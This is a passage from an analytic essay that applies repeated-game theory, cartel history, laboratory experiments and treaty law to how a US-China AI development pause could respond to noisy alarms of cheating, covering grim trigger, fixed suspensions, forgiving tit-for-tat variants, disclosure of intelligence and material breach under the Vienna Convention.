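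Another way to reduce the damage is to penalize only the suspect. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994), the game theorists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin showed that very patient players can get close to full cooperation despite noise, if the signals indicate whose cheating is the more likely cause. The players can then transfer value from the suspect to the other side, whereas a suspension destroys value for both. After an alarm about China, for instance, China would keep pausing for two quarters while the United States developed. Together the two sides would get 5 points per quarter, compared with 6 in a pause and 2 in a race. If a new alarm during those two quarters restarted the count, the rule would deter cheating, and the pause would be worth about 29.

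Green and Porter exclude responses that penalize only the suspected cheat, because the firms in their model can't single one out. Two governments can, but the suspect would have to keep its own development paused while its rival gained half a year, even if it had not cheated. A government that believes the AI race will decide everything would not agree to that.

### The railway cartel of the 1880s

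Economists have tested the Green-Porter model most closely on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railroads that carried freight, mainly grain, from Chicago to the East Coast. Cartels were still legal in the United States at the time. The railroads hired a consultant, Albert Fink, who announced an official price each week and had men count the railcars leaving Chicago, so each company could see how much its rivals carried, but not whether they were giving customers secret discounts.

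Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railroads had switched between cooperation and price wars, and rejected the hypothesis of no switching. According to a 2022 MIT lecture by the economist Glenn Ellison, the price over 328 weeks averaged about 28 cents per hundred pounds when the railroads cooperated and 16 cents during price wars, which took up about 28% of the weeks. In one case the price fell from 35 cents to 16 within a week, too suddenly for a change in costs to explain. In the running example, a three-quarter suspension would take up about 23% of the time, so the cartel spent roughly as much time in price wars as the model predicts for a working agreement.

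The model also predicts when the wars should start, and Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found some support for this. Wars were somewhat more likely to begin after one railroad had carried an unusually large share of the traffic. Once a war began, each week of it had about a 93% chance of being followed by another, so wars lasted about 14 weeks on average. But the link between traffic shares and the start of wars was weak. A railroad that secretly cut its price could gain a good deal of business while raising the risk of a war by only a few percentage points, so cheating would have been profitable. Ellison also found signs that some railroads did cheat. Fink may have been too slow to start price wars, or he may have used a trigger that the data don't capture, but with only 8 to 11 wars to study, it is hard to tell.

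If Fink was too lenient, the railroads lost money in price wars and still faced cheating, because the price wars were too weakly tied to cheating to prevent it. An AI pause could have the same problem if governments occasionally suspended it for political reasons but did not respond to many real alarms.

In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed studies of many cartels and doubt that price wars hold them together. Actual price wars, unlike the threat of them, were rarely a sign of success. They cite an older study by Paul MacAvoy, who thought the railway cartels had simply failed because they couldn't stop cheating. Successful cartels preferred to spend money on monitoring and negotiate smaller penalties. In the Sugar Institute, an American trade group, an accused firm could try to prove its innocence, and in most regions the other members either ignored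 a violation or matched it. Bromine producers usually settled violations with a payment from one firm to another.

These cartels had advantages that two governments would lack, since money could make up for most of the harm and the firms often had joint sales offices or shared books. Cartels that lasted also leave more records than those that collapsed. Even so, when real firms could find out what had happened before they responded, they generally did, which counts against copying the theoretical model too literally.

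### An experiment with noisy signals

Aoyagi and Fréchette tested the theory in a laboratory, where 240 people recruited at Ohio State University played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. In each round, players got 25 points each if both cooperated and 16 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 28 and the other player got 15. The game had a 10% chance of ending after every round, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9.

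The players never saw each other's choices. Both saw the same number, which averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected. The experimenters added random noise to this number and varied the amount. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone always defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone always cooperates.

| Noise in the signal | Best payoff in theory under equal treatment | Average payoff in the experiment |
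|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Low | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Medium | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| High | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal | 0 | 0.27 |

Noise reduced cooperation much more gradually than the theory predicts. Some of the cooperation under high noise probably had little to do with deterrence, because players who met a new partner every round still averaged 0.42. With experience, players learned to cooperate more when cooperation was possible in theory and less when it wasn't.

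Hardly anyone seems to have used either of the rules in this section. When signals were noisy, players mostly cooperated if the latest number was high enough. Numbers from two rounds back had no detectable effect, which rules out grim trigger as a general description of their play. A fixed one-round suspension also fitted the data poorly. In a later experiment, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, 2019) found that people used more lenient strategies when monitoring was imperfect, and that this reduced the damage from noise.

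Because the players had no treaty, could not discuss a rule beforehand, and earned between $20 and $37, the experiments are weak evidence of how governments would behave. They do suggest that people without an agreed rule tend to settle on short, forgiving responses, so negotiators who want a long fixed term will probably have to write it into the treaty.

### The case for grim trigger, and second thoughts after it fires

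Grim trigger still has advantages. The rule fits in one sentence and leaves no restart date to argue about. The threat is also credible in a narrow sense, because once one side is developing, the other gets 1 point for developing too and 0 for holding back, so no outside power has to enforce it. Grim trigger is hard to exploit because a government can set off an alarm only once. Under a fixed suspension, a government could decide that one burst of secret training was worth three quarters of open racing, and do it again after the pause resumed. This protection matters most when detection is poor, since grim trigger deters cheating at detection rates as low as about 27%.

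After an alarm triggers the rule, the two sides face a race worth 10 points to each, while a fresh pause under the same rule would be worth 20.7. Both would gain by meeting, declaring the alarm a misunderstanding and restarting the pause. If they expect this beforehand, the threat of an endless race is not credible, and the penalty lasts only as long as the talks. The table of suspensions shows that one or two quarters would be too short to deter cheating. If the talks took a year, the rule would in effect be a fairly good four-quarter suspension, but its length would depend on diplomacy and domestic politics.

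A fixed-length suspension faces the same pressure on a smaller scale. One quarter into a three-quarter suspension, both sides would rather resume the pause at once. They have less to gain from reopening the deal, and a date already in the treaty gives officials a reason to wait, but the two governments can still amend the treaty if both want to. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), the economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin analyzed which threats remain credible when both sides can renegotiate. A one-sided response can remain credible because the side carrying it out benefits from continuing. In the running example, the United States would get 5 points per quarter while China alone paused, and would refuse to go back early to 3.

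New evidence is a better reason to end a suspension early than mutual regret. In the model, the governments never learn anything more about an alarm, but in the Kumchang-ri case an inspection settled what satellites couldn't. If an inspection reliably clears complying countries and never clears cheats, releasing the cleared countries early reduces the harm from false alarms without weakening deterrence. A treaty could therefore set three quarters as the default and allow a shorter term only after an inspection. Agreement between the two governments that the alarm was probably false should not be enough.

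### Progress made during a suspension

Green and Porter assume an industry that stays the same over time, so when a price war ends and firms raise their prices, they are back where they started. But if both countries resumed full AI development for three quarters, they would have stronger models, new training methods and more chips, and the next pause would begin from there.

The running example ignores this, and so understates the harm suspensions would do. With 23% of all quarters under suspension, ten years of a pause that both sides obeyed would include about nine quarters of development at full speed, all caused by false alarms. If the pause is meant to give safety research time to catch up, suspensions would take away a large part of that time. If some level of capability is dangerous in itself, one suspension might be enough to reach it, and restoring the pause afterward would be too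 late.

The two sides would also progress at different speeds. If Bessent is right that China is many years behind in AI chips, the United States would gain more from every suspension. It might then set a low evidence threshold and accept the false alarms, while China would see each one as a permanent loss. The temptation to cheat could also change, because a quarter of secret work is worth more when both sides are closer to a decisive advance. The three-quarter suspension carries a penalty of 2.06 points, so it would no longer deter cheating if the gain from cheating rose from 2 to 2.1.

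Negotiators could try to undo part of the progress by requiring each side to delete or lock away the models it trained during a suspension. Copies of a model are easy to hide, so compliance would be hard to verify. Even if both governments complied, their researchers would still remember which methods had worked.

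## Tit-for-tat, forgiveness and contrition

Grim trigger and fixed-length suspension set the length of a response in advance, while under tit-for-tat it depends on what the other side does. Each side starts by pausing and then does each quarter what the other appeared to do the quarter before. If China appears to develop for one quarter and then pause, the United States develops only in the following quarter. If China appears to keep developing, the United States does too. The rule became famous around 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry and won both of his tournaments, but every program in them had accurate information about its opponent's past moves.

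### From one false alarm to a chain of reprisals

Suppose that both sides are complying when the United States gets a false alarm about China, and that nobody makes another mistake afterward.

| Quarter | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses, but gets a false alarm | Pauses |
| 2 | Develops | Pauses |
| 3 | Pauses | Develops |
| 4 | Develops | Pauses |
| 5 | Pauses | Develops |

In quarter 2 the United States develops in response to a violation that never happened. China knows only that the United States has broken the pause, so it develops in quarter 3. By then the United States has seen China pause for a quarter and has gone back to pausing. The two sides continue to alternate, each getting 5 points one quarter and 0 the next, and each believes that the other started it.

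A second mistake can make this worse. *Include noise*, a page in the documentation of the Axelrod tournament software, shows a game in which one wrong move starts this alternation and a second, four rounds later, leaves both players defecting in every round after that.

With realistic monitoring, mistakes would keep happening. Let each side act on its own alarms about the other, with a false alarm rate a and a detection rate d, and let x be the share of quarters in which each side develops in the long run. A side develops in a given quarter for one of two reasons. Either the other side paused in the quarter before and set off a false alarm, or it developed and was caught:

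x = (1 − x) × a + x × d

x = a ÷ (1 + a − d)

A higher detection rate makes x larger, because a chain of reprisals ends when one side fails to notice that the other has developed, and good monitoring makes that rare. One false alarm leads to one quarter of development, and each quarter of development draws another in reprisal with probability d, the detection rate. The average total is 1 ÷ (1 − d) quarters of development, which is 2.5 at a detection rate of 60% and 20 at 95%.

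If false alarms and missed violations are equally likely, then a equals 1 − d and x is one half, however small the error rate. Rarer errors only slow the slide. This fits the finding in Molander's *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985) that tit-for-tat performs drastically worse even when the noise is arbitrarily low.

### When tit-for-tat deters cheating

At the running example's rates of 5% and 60%, each side develops in 11% of quarters (0.05 ÷ 0.45) and gets about 2.88 points per quarter, close to the 3 it would get from an unbroken pause. But tit-for-tat doesn't deter cheating at these rates.

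Suppose China develops for one quarter and then goes back to pausing, whatever the United States does. China gains 2 points if the United States is pausing in that quarter, and 1 point in the 5% of cases in which the United States is acting on a false alarm, for an average gain of 1.95. Cheating also raises the chance of an American reprisal in the next quarter from 5% to 60%, and a reprisal lowers China's payoff from 3 to 0. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.55 × 3, or about 1.49, which is less than the average gain, so China benefits from cheating.

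At a detection rate of 95%, the cheater would lose 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43 from the same cheating, which is more than it would gain. But false alarms would now lead each side to develop half of the time, and its average payoff would be only 2.25. With false alarms at 5%, the detection rate has to be at least about 77% for a reprisal of one quarter to deter cheating.

### Leaving some alarms unanswered

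Molander's remedy was generosity, which means sometimes cooperating even after the other player seems to have defected. Suppose detection is at 95% and each side leaves a random 19% of its alarms unanswered. A complying side then suffers a reprisal about 4% of the time instead of 5%, and a cheat about 77% of the time instead of 95%. Each side develops in 15% of quarters instead of 50%, and the average payoff rises to 2.83. A side that cheats for one quarter gains 1.96 and loses 1.97, so the rule still deters cheating, but only barely.

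A government with good detection can therefore let some alarms go unanswered. At a detection rate of 60% it cannot, because the other side already gains from cheating even if every alarm is answered. This is awkward for negotiators, since a government will most want to give the benefit of the doubt when its evidence is poor.

The payoffs limit how much a side can forgive. With perfect evidence and no discounting, cheating gains 2 points and a reprisal takes away 3, so a side can forgive up to a third of violations without making cheating worthwhile. Molander showed that a generous player who stays within such a limit doesn't risk exploitation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached about the same figure in 1992 by simulating evolution with the payoffs of the running example. Strict tit-for-tat drove out the habitual defectors, and then a version that forgave about a third of defections replaced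 it.

A government would find such a policy strange to carry out. If it forgave the alarms that looked weakest, it would have to keep the choice unpredictable, because a rival that knew which alarms would go unanswered would cheat in the ways that set them off. The president would more or less have to choose at random. Answering every alarm with somewhat less than full development would affect the rival's calculation similarly and be easier to explain to Congress.

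### Accepting a reprisal, or starting over

Contrite tit-for-tat is meant for a side that has broken the pause by mistake and knows it. *The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) explains that players using this strategy keep track of each side's "standing". A side loses its good standing if it develops while the other is in good standing, and regains it by pausing. A side using the strategy develops only when its own standing is good and the other's is bad.

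Suppose a Chinese company secretly trains a forbidden model, and the United States detects it and responds by developing for one quarter. If Beijing has found out about the company by then, it knows that China is in bad standing and pauses throughout the reprisal. Both sides pause again the next quarter. Under plain tit-for-tat, China would have retaliated in turn and set off the chain of reprisals.

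Boerlijst and colleagues found that contrite tit-for-tat is as good as plain tit-for-tat at invading populations of defectors, and much better at recovering from mistakes in carrying out a move. But it is vulnerable to mistakes in perception, such as false alarms. If China has complied, it has nothing to be contrite about, so it sees the American reprisal as an unprovoked violation and develops in response. Washington thinks its reprisal was justified, so it counts China's response as a fresh violation. The two sides then take turns retaliating, exactly as in the table.

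Contrition can also fail after a real lapse. Beijing might not know what the company had done, or it might know but not realize that the Americans had seen the lapse and were responding to it. Boyd and Mathew (2021) note that players are often unaware that they have erred, and that cooperation can then collapse because the two sides believe different things about what happened. They add that generosity and win-stay, lose-shift solve the problem when these errors are rare, but that nobody has shown they work when errors are frequent.

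Contrition could do more if both governments saw every alarm. China could then accept a reprisal after any alarm about itself, whether or not it had cheated, and no chain of retaliation would start. This is the one-sided penalty of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin. At a detection rate of 60%, the penalty would have to last two quarters to deter cheating.

Win-stay, lose-shift, which game theorists also call Pavlov, ignores who was to blame. A side pauses if both sides did the same thing last quarter and develops otherwise. After one wrong move, both develop for a quarter and then both pause again. In the running example, this amounts to a one-quarter suspension, which is too short to deter cheating even when detection is perfect. Against a rival that never stops developing, a side using the rule pauses every other quarter and gains nothing from doing so.

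A simpler remedy is to wait for a second alarm in a row before responding, which game theorists call tit-for-two-tats. If false alarms are independent, a complying side sets off two in a row once every 420 quarters on average.

### How the variants did in tournaments and simulations

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov. They tested them with the 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament, with 1% of all moves coming out wrong. They also ran simulations in which higher-scoring programs became more common with each generation. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against programs not adapted to noise. Once the others had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly and opponents couldn't exploit it. Pavlov did well against some opponents and badly against others.

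The errors in this tournament were mistakes in making a move, the kind that contrition can repair. The result is therefore encouraging for cases where companies break a pause without their government's knowledge, but it provides little evidence about false alarms.

Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, had security and trade agreements in mind and let the two kinds of error occur at different rates. Errors that made a player look more cooperative than it was helped forgiving strategies escape endless defection and out-of-step reprisals, but also opened them to exploitation. The formula for x includes both effects, since missed violations cut chains of reprisals short but also lower the expected penalty for cheating.

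### How people play when moves go wrong

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports the fullest experiment on the subject. At Harvard, 384 volunteers played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. A player who cooperated paid a cost to give the partner 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times that amount. Each game had a 1-in-8 chance of ending after every round. In the main sessions, the computer had a 1-in-8 chance of reversing each move a player chose. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's.

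Players cooperated 49% to 61% of the time when the benefit was at least twice the cost, which was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. They cooperated 32% of the time when the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, which was too low. The researchers then estimated which strategies people had used and simulated what each strategy would earn against that mix of players.

| Strategy | Share of players, ratio 1.5 | Points per game, ratio 1.5 | Share of players, ratio 4 | Points per game, ratio 4 |
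|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | 5% | 1.5 | 20% | 29.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 19% | 2.4 | 7% | 29.0 |
| Grim trigger | 14% | 3.0 | 4% | 24.0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0% | 0.7 | 0% | 25.4 |
| Always defect | 29% | 3.7 | 23% | 21.0 |

At the higher ratio, waiting for a second defection earned more than grim trigger did, and many players realized this. In the games that could support cooperation, about two-thirds of cooperating players kept cooperating after their partner's first defection. Many said afterward that they had attributed the defection to chance. When Fudenberg and colleagues ran the game at a ratio of 4 without errors, only 42% kept cooperating.

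At a ratio of 1.5, however, the lenient players did badly and always defecting was best. The running example has the same ratio while the pause holds, since pausing takes 2 points from a side and gives the other 3. Cooperation is still possible there because monitoring is less noisy in some respects and the players value the future slightly more. But the great success of leniency at a ratio of 4 doesn't carry over to a pause in which cheating is very tempting.

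Some players were also slow to retaliate but then never returned to cooperation. At a ratio of 2, an estimated 62% used lenient strategies but only 29% used forgiving ones. The most common strategy was to tolerate two bad rounds in a row, then defect for the rest of the game after a third.

The basic finding has held up. FORRT's page on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one replication, by a team led by the economist Colin Camerer in 2016, and records it as successful. That team tested one main result from each of 18 economics papers, so it didn't check every strategy estimate. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar describe a different kind of experiment with a similar result. Noise reduced people's cooperation when their partner followed strict tit-for-tat, and a more generous partner could prevent this.

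In the Harvard experiment, both players saw the move actually made, and a player who made an error knew it. Two governments watching each other's data centers would often have neither advantage.

### When each side has its own evidence

Under what game theorists call private monitoring, each player gets its own noisy signals about the other and doesn't see the other's signals. Private monitoring undermines threats that work well when alarms are public.

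Under a rule that deters cheating, Washington has to respond even to alarms it believes are false, because Beijing is watching to see whether it will. But when only Washington knows of an alarm, nobody can tell that it ignored it, while a response would look like a violation to Beijing and might start a chain of reprisals. So Washington does nothing, but if it always does nothing, China can cheat freely.

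Aoyagi and colleagues describe two ways theorists have found to sustain cooperation. One is for each side to remain unsure what kind of opponent it has. If China might be a habitual cheat, an alarm would give Washington new information about China and so a reason to act. The other is to set the chance of a reprisal so that the expected loss from cheating exactly equals the gain. Each side is then indifferent between developing and pausing, whatever evidence the other has, so it has no reason to break the rule.

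In the running example, leaving about 19% of alarms unanswered at a detection rate of 95% comes very close to that point. Without the generosity, a government would have good reason not to carry out its own reprisals. China can't tell an American reprisal from American cheating and answers both in the same way, so if the United States gains nothing by cheating, it gains nothing by a reprisal either. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that in three of their four games, a player facing tit-for-tat would likewise earn more by always cooperating than by playing tit-for-tat in return.

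A treaty that relies on indifference would be fragile, though. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, proved that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable, so small changes in how opponents behave can upset them. There is also a limit to how far a cleverer rule can make up for bad monitoring. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a bound on the strength of players' incentives, given how much they value the future and how precise the monitoring is. The bound applies to both public and private evidence.

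People do better than the theory predicts. In the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, 206 people in New York played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 10% chance of the game ending after each round. One group saw every move correctly. In the second group, each signal about a player's move was wrong 10% of the time, and both players saw both signals. In the third, the signals were equally unreliable, but each player saw only the signal about their partner's move.

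| What players saw | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation after cooperating and getting a bad signal | Estimated share of lenient strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual moves | 46% | 41% | 33% |
| Noisy signals, seen by both | 58% | 55% | 48% |
| Noisy signals, seen by one | 46% | 47% | 51% |

Cooperation survived when signals were private. The 12-point gap between the two noisy groups was not statistically significant, but players with private signals seemed somewhat slower to return to cooperation after it broke down.

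To keep cheating unprofitable, players have to react more strongly to a bad signal when signals are less reliable. Aoyagi and colleagues found that their players did the opposite, reacting less to noisy signals than to accurate ones, and report that the economists Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama had found the same when they varied the noise. This should worry the designers of a pause. It is natural to react less to weak evidence, and few players in the laboratory exploited this, but a government looking for an advantage might.

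Honest communication would solve much of the problem. In 1998, Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, showed that under certain conditions, patient players with private signals can sustain cooperation if they can tell each other what they have seen. Once both sides have reported their alarms, both know about them and can respond together.

It is difficult to make honest reporting worthwhile. If accusing China of cheating lets the United States develop alone, the United States gets 5 points instead of 3 and has a reason to make false accusations. If an accusation leads both sides to suspend the pause, the United States drops to 1 point and has a reason to keep quiet even about real cheating. The theory works by making a player's payoff independent of its own reports. In a pause, the response to an accusation would have to leave the accuser neither better nor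 worse off, which would be hard to arrange between two governments that disagree about what a quarter of development is worth.

### Why governments sit on evidence of violations

Even a government that gains nothing from lying may not want to say what it knows. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. Publishing evidence of a violation helps rally others against the violator, but it also shows how the accuser got the evidence. The violator can then switch to other phones, move its equipment underground or arrest the informant.

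In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons program. American officials recognized that publicity would help other countries act together, but they kept the information to themselves. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States had released its photographs of Soviet missiles, to enormous effect. In an intelligence memo the next year, American officials complained that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future."

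Carnegie and Carson give another reason for silence in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), which studies what the United States did when it learned of other countries' nuclear programs. It tended to hide a violation when it believed it couldn't reverse the program and publicity would drive other states to break the rules too. Otherwise it shared what it knew. With an AI pause, Washington might fear the reaction at home. If disclosing a violation would lead Congress to demand an end to the pause, a president who still hoped to save it could decide to say nothing.

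Secrecy about evidence is bad for contrition. If the evidence comes from an informant inside a Chinese laboratory, Washington can respond without explaining itself, but Beijing may then mistake the response for cheating. Washington can accuse China without giving details, but outsiders then find it hard to understand how a country reached its conclusion, as Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* points out. Or Washington can name the laboratory and risk the informant's life. This choice will be common with covert projects, because insiders and ordinary intelligence work are the sources Scher trusts most for finding them.

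Carnegie and Carson suggest giving the evidence to an international organization that can keep it secret. Its inspectors could study the American material, investigate for themselves, and announce only their conclusions. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Carnegie and Carson examined how this had worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They found that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

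An AI inspectorate of this kind could turn many private alarms into public ones. Beijing would know that an alarm existed and could accept a reprisal, or invite inspectors in to clear its name, without learning who had raised it. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge a drawback, which is that governments with large intelligence services decide which violations the inspectors hear about. An inspectorate that received most of its tips from Washington would have trouble persuading Beijing that it was neutral, and a pause with only two parties would lack a large membership to balance Washington's influence.

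### Small violations that add up

Forgiveness can be exploited, because a rival that knows the first alarm will go unanswered can cheat a little, stop, and cheat again. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor argued in *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1993) that unreliable monitoring, rather than any particular version of tit-for-tat, creates a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit.

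Tit-for-two-tats is especially easy to exploit. A side that develops every second quarter never cheats twice in a row, so it draws a response only if a false alarm falls next to a true one. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that alternating like this would beat tit-for-two-tats in every version of their game. Hardly any of their players tried it. In the games that could support cooperation, the best cooperative strategy would have earned only 0.2% to 5.3% less than the best exploitative one against the mix of strategies that people used. But those players had only 90 minutes to play and a few dollars at stake, while a government would have years to study the other side's habits.

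A running count of alarms is harder to exploit than waiting for two in a row. In the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, many of the players with private signals seem to have kept such a count. Always defecting was the strategy that best fitted these players. In the second-best fit, the count starts at zero, goes up by one after a good signal and down by one after a bad one, and stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates unless the count is negative.

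Equal steps would be too lenient for a pause with the running example's error rates. A side that cheats every second quarter sets off an alarm in only about a third of all quarters, so its good marks would outnumber its bad ones. An alarm multiplies the odds of cheating by 12, while a quiet quarter divides them by only about 2.4, so it takes nearly three quiet quarters to cancel one alarm. A better count would add 3 points for each alarm, subtract 1 for each quiet quarter without going below zero, and trigger a response at 5. The table gives the average wait for a response if all alarms are independent.

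| Response comes after | Complying side | Side that always cheats | Side that cheats every second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 20 quarters | 1.7 quarters | 2.3 quarters |
| Two alarms in a row | 420 quarters | 4.4 quarters | 48 quarters |
| A count of 5 | 221 quarters | 3.6 quarters | 7.2 quarters |

The count treats a second alarm within two or three quarters of the first as related to it. This catches the alternating cheat in under two years instead of twelve, and a complying side still faces a false response only about once in 55 years.

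But it doesn't make small violations unprofitable. A side with a clean record that cheated for one quarter would usually set off at most one alarm. Even if reaching a count of 5 ended the pause for good, the side would gain 2 points from that quarter of cheating and lose less than 1 on average. A side that cheated in one quarter out of four would usually bring its count back down in between, and could expect to go about ten years without a response.

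The two governments could also count alarms over a longer period and respond after, say, four in five years. A complying side has about a 2% chance of setting off that many in any given five years, and a side that cheats one quarter in four has about a 56% chance. By then the cheating side would have had more than a year of secret development. If a rival can gain a decisive lead in that time, leniency is unsafe however the alarms are counted, and the two sides would need monitoring good enough to justify responding to the first alarm.

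## Ending or suspending a pause treaty for material breach

Unlike players in a repeated game, who can adopt any response rule, governments that sign a treaty start with a default rule, because international law limits how a party may respond when the other violates it. Most of these limits are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), an agreement among about 120 states on how treaties begin, operate and end. A pause treaty could replace many of these limits with its own terms, but any it did not replace would still apply.

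### What Article 60 permits

Under Article 60 of the Convention, if one party to a two-party treaty materially breaches it, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention doesn't allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

The article therefore permits both total and graduated responses. Termination is the legal equivalent of grim trigger, and suspending the whole treaty for three quarters would be a fixed-length suspension. Under a partial suspension, the United States could restart some training runs while continuing to declare its chips and admit inspectors. That would preserve a flow of evidence that both sides would need to restore the pause.

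Article 60 does not tie the size of the response to the size of the breach. Once a breach is material, the other side may go straight to termination. The article also sets no length for a suspension and no condition for ending one. Article 72 adds only that the parties must not obstruct the treaty's resumption while it is suspended. Removing monitoring equipment would presumably violate that duty, but training new models probably would not if the suspension covered the ban on training.

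Whether a breach is "material" depends more on which provision was violated than on how much damage resulted. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the text, wanted the term to cover secondary provisions that a party had considered essential when it signed. Refusing an inspection could therefore be a material breach even if no forbidden training had taken place. Lawyers disagree about whether trivial violations of essential provisions count. The American Law Institute's 1987 restatement of US foreign relations law counts only "significant" violations, so a training run that accidentally went slightly over the limit would probably not qualify.

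Treaties with many parties have different rules, and an AI pause might well become one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition that the United States and China would lead and as many other countries as possible would join. After a material breach of such a treaty, Article 60 offers these responses:

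| Who responds | Permitted response | Toward whom |
|---|---|---|
| All the other parties, if they agree unanimously | Termination, or suspension in whole or in part | The violator alone, or everyone |
| A party that the breach specially affects | Suspension in whole or in part | The violator alone |
| Any complying party, if the breach radically changes every party's position | Suspension in whole or in part | Everyone, for its own obligations |

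Suspending a pause only with respect to the violator makes little sense, because the United States can't resume training models with respect to China while still pausing with respect to Japan. The drafters of the rule on radical change had disarmament treaties in mind, and the rule probably covers an AI pause too, since one country's secret lead could endanger all the others. It would let the United States resume development without asking dozens of other members. But it permits only suspension, so no single government could use it to end the treaty.

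### Notice, objections and lost rights

A government that wants to use Article 60 must follow Articles 65 to 67. It must notify the other side in writing of what it intends to do and why, then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency", which the Convention doesn't define. If nobody objects, it may go ahead by sending a formal document. But an accused government would almost certainly object, and the two sides would then have to seek a settlement through negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means. If they found none within 12 months of the objection, either could start a conciliation procedure through the UN Secretary-General, which ends in a recommendation.

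The three-month wait is useful after a false alarm. It would have been just long enough to clear up the Novaya Zemlya tremor, which took eleven weeks, but too short for the suspicions about Kumchang-ri, which took nine months. Article 68 lets the accuser withdraw its notification at any time before it takes effect, so a government that learned its suspicion was wrong could back down without having broken the pause.

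When an alarm is true, a delay in ending the treaty benefits the cheat. In the running example with perfect detection, cheating is worth 14 points if the other side responds with grim trigger at the next review. If the other side instead keeps pausing through three months of notice, the cheat collects 5 points for a second quarter, and cheating is worth 17.6. That is still far below the 30 points for compliance. Notice and a year of failed talks could together take up to five quarters, which would raise the value of cheating to 28.7. One more quarter, perhaps spent on conciliation, would raise it to 30.9, which is more than compliance is worth, so the threat would no longer deter cheating.

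Under Article 45, a state loses its right to end or suspend a treaty over a breach if it knows the facts and then agrees that the treaty continues, or behaves as though it has accepted this. Suppose the United States discovers a hidden Chinese data center, says nothing, and continues the pause for two years. It might no longer be able to cite that data center as a reason for ending the treaty, though it could still respond to a new violation.

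Under a rule that waits for several alarms to accumulate, the United States may lose the right to invoke older violations because it stayed silent about them. It could protect itself by writing to China after each discovery and reserving its rights, but the letters would reveal what American intelligence knew. A treaty clause stating that silence does not waive any rights would be a better solution.

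### Where the United States and China stand

The United States signed the Convention in April 1970, but the Senate has never consented to it. The government regards many of the Convention's provisions as customary law, according to a State Department statement quoted in the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a guide for judges. Customary rules bind states even if they have not joined a treaty, because states generally follow these rules and regard them as law. China joined the Convention in 1997 but rejected Article 66, which contains the conciliation procedure.

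The Convention binds only its parties, so customary law would fill the gaps in a treaty between Washington and Beijing. In its 1997 judgment in *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)*, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that Article 60 reflects customary law in many respects and that Articles 65 to 67 do so at least in general. The proper length of notice, however, varies from case to case, and the parties should work it out in good faith.

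The two powers would therefore have the right to respond to a material breach. They would have to give notice first, but they would not be bound by a firm three-month period or required to go through conciliation. Neither accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so unless the treaty named a judge, each side would decide for itself whether the other had cheated.

### Acting on a suspicion

A state has the right to terminate or suspend the treaty only if the other side has actually committed a breach, and an honest but mistaken belief that it has done so is not enough. In the running example, if the United States terminated the pause after a single alarm, it would have no right to do so in 61% of cases. If it waited for a second, independent alarm, that figure would fall to 12%. An unjustified termination is a repudiation of the treaty, which is itself a material breach, so it would give China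 the right to terminate.

Green and Porter's rule requires a suspension even after a false alarm, which would be illegal under the default law. However, Article 57 allows parties to suspend a treaty when its own terms provide for it. Negotiators who want a fixed-length suspension can therefore write into the treaty that an alarm, rather than a proven breach, triggers it.

The 1997 case shows what can happen when governments act before a breach. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to jointly build dams on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros, for electricity, flood control and shipping. In 1989 Hungary suspended and then abandoned most of its share of the work because it feared for the environment and for Budapest's drinking water. Czechoslovakia had nearly finished its work at Gabčíkovo. In November 1991 it began building a substitute called Variant C, a dam entirely on its own territory.

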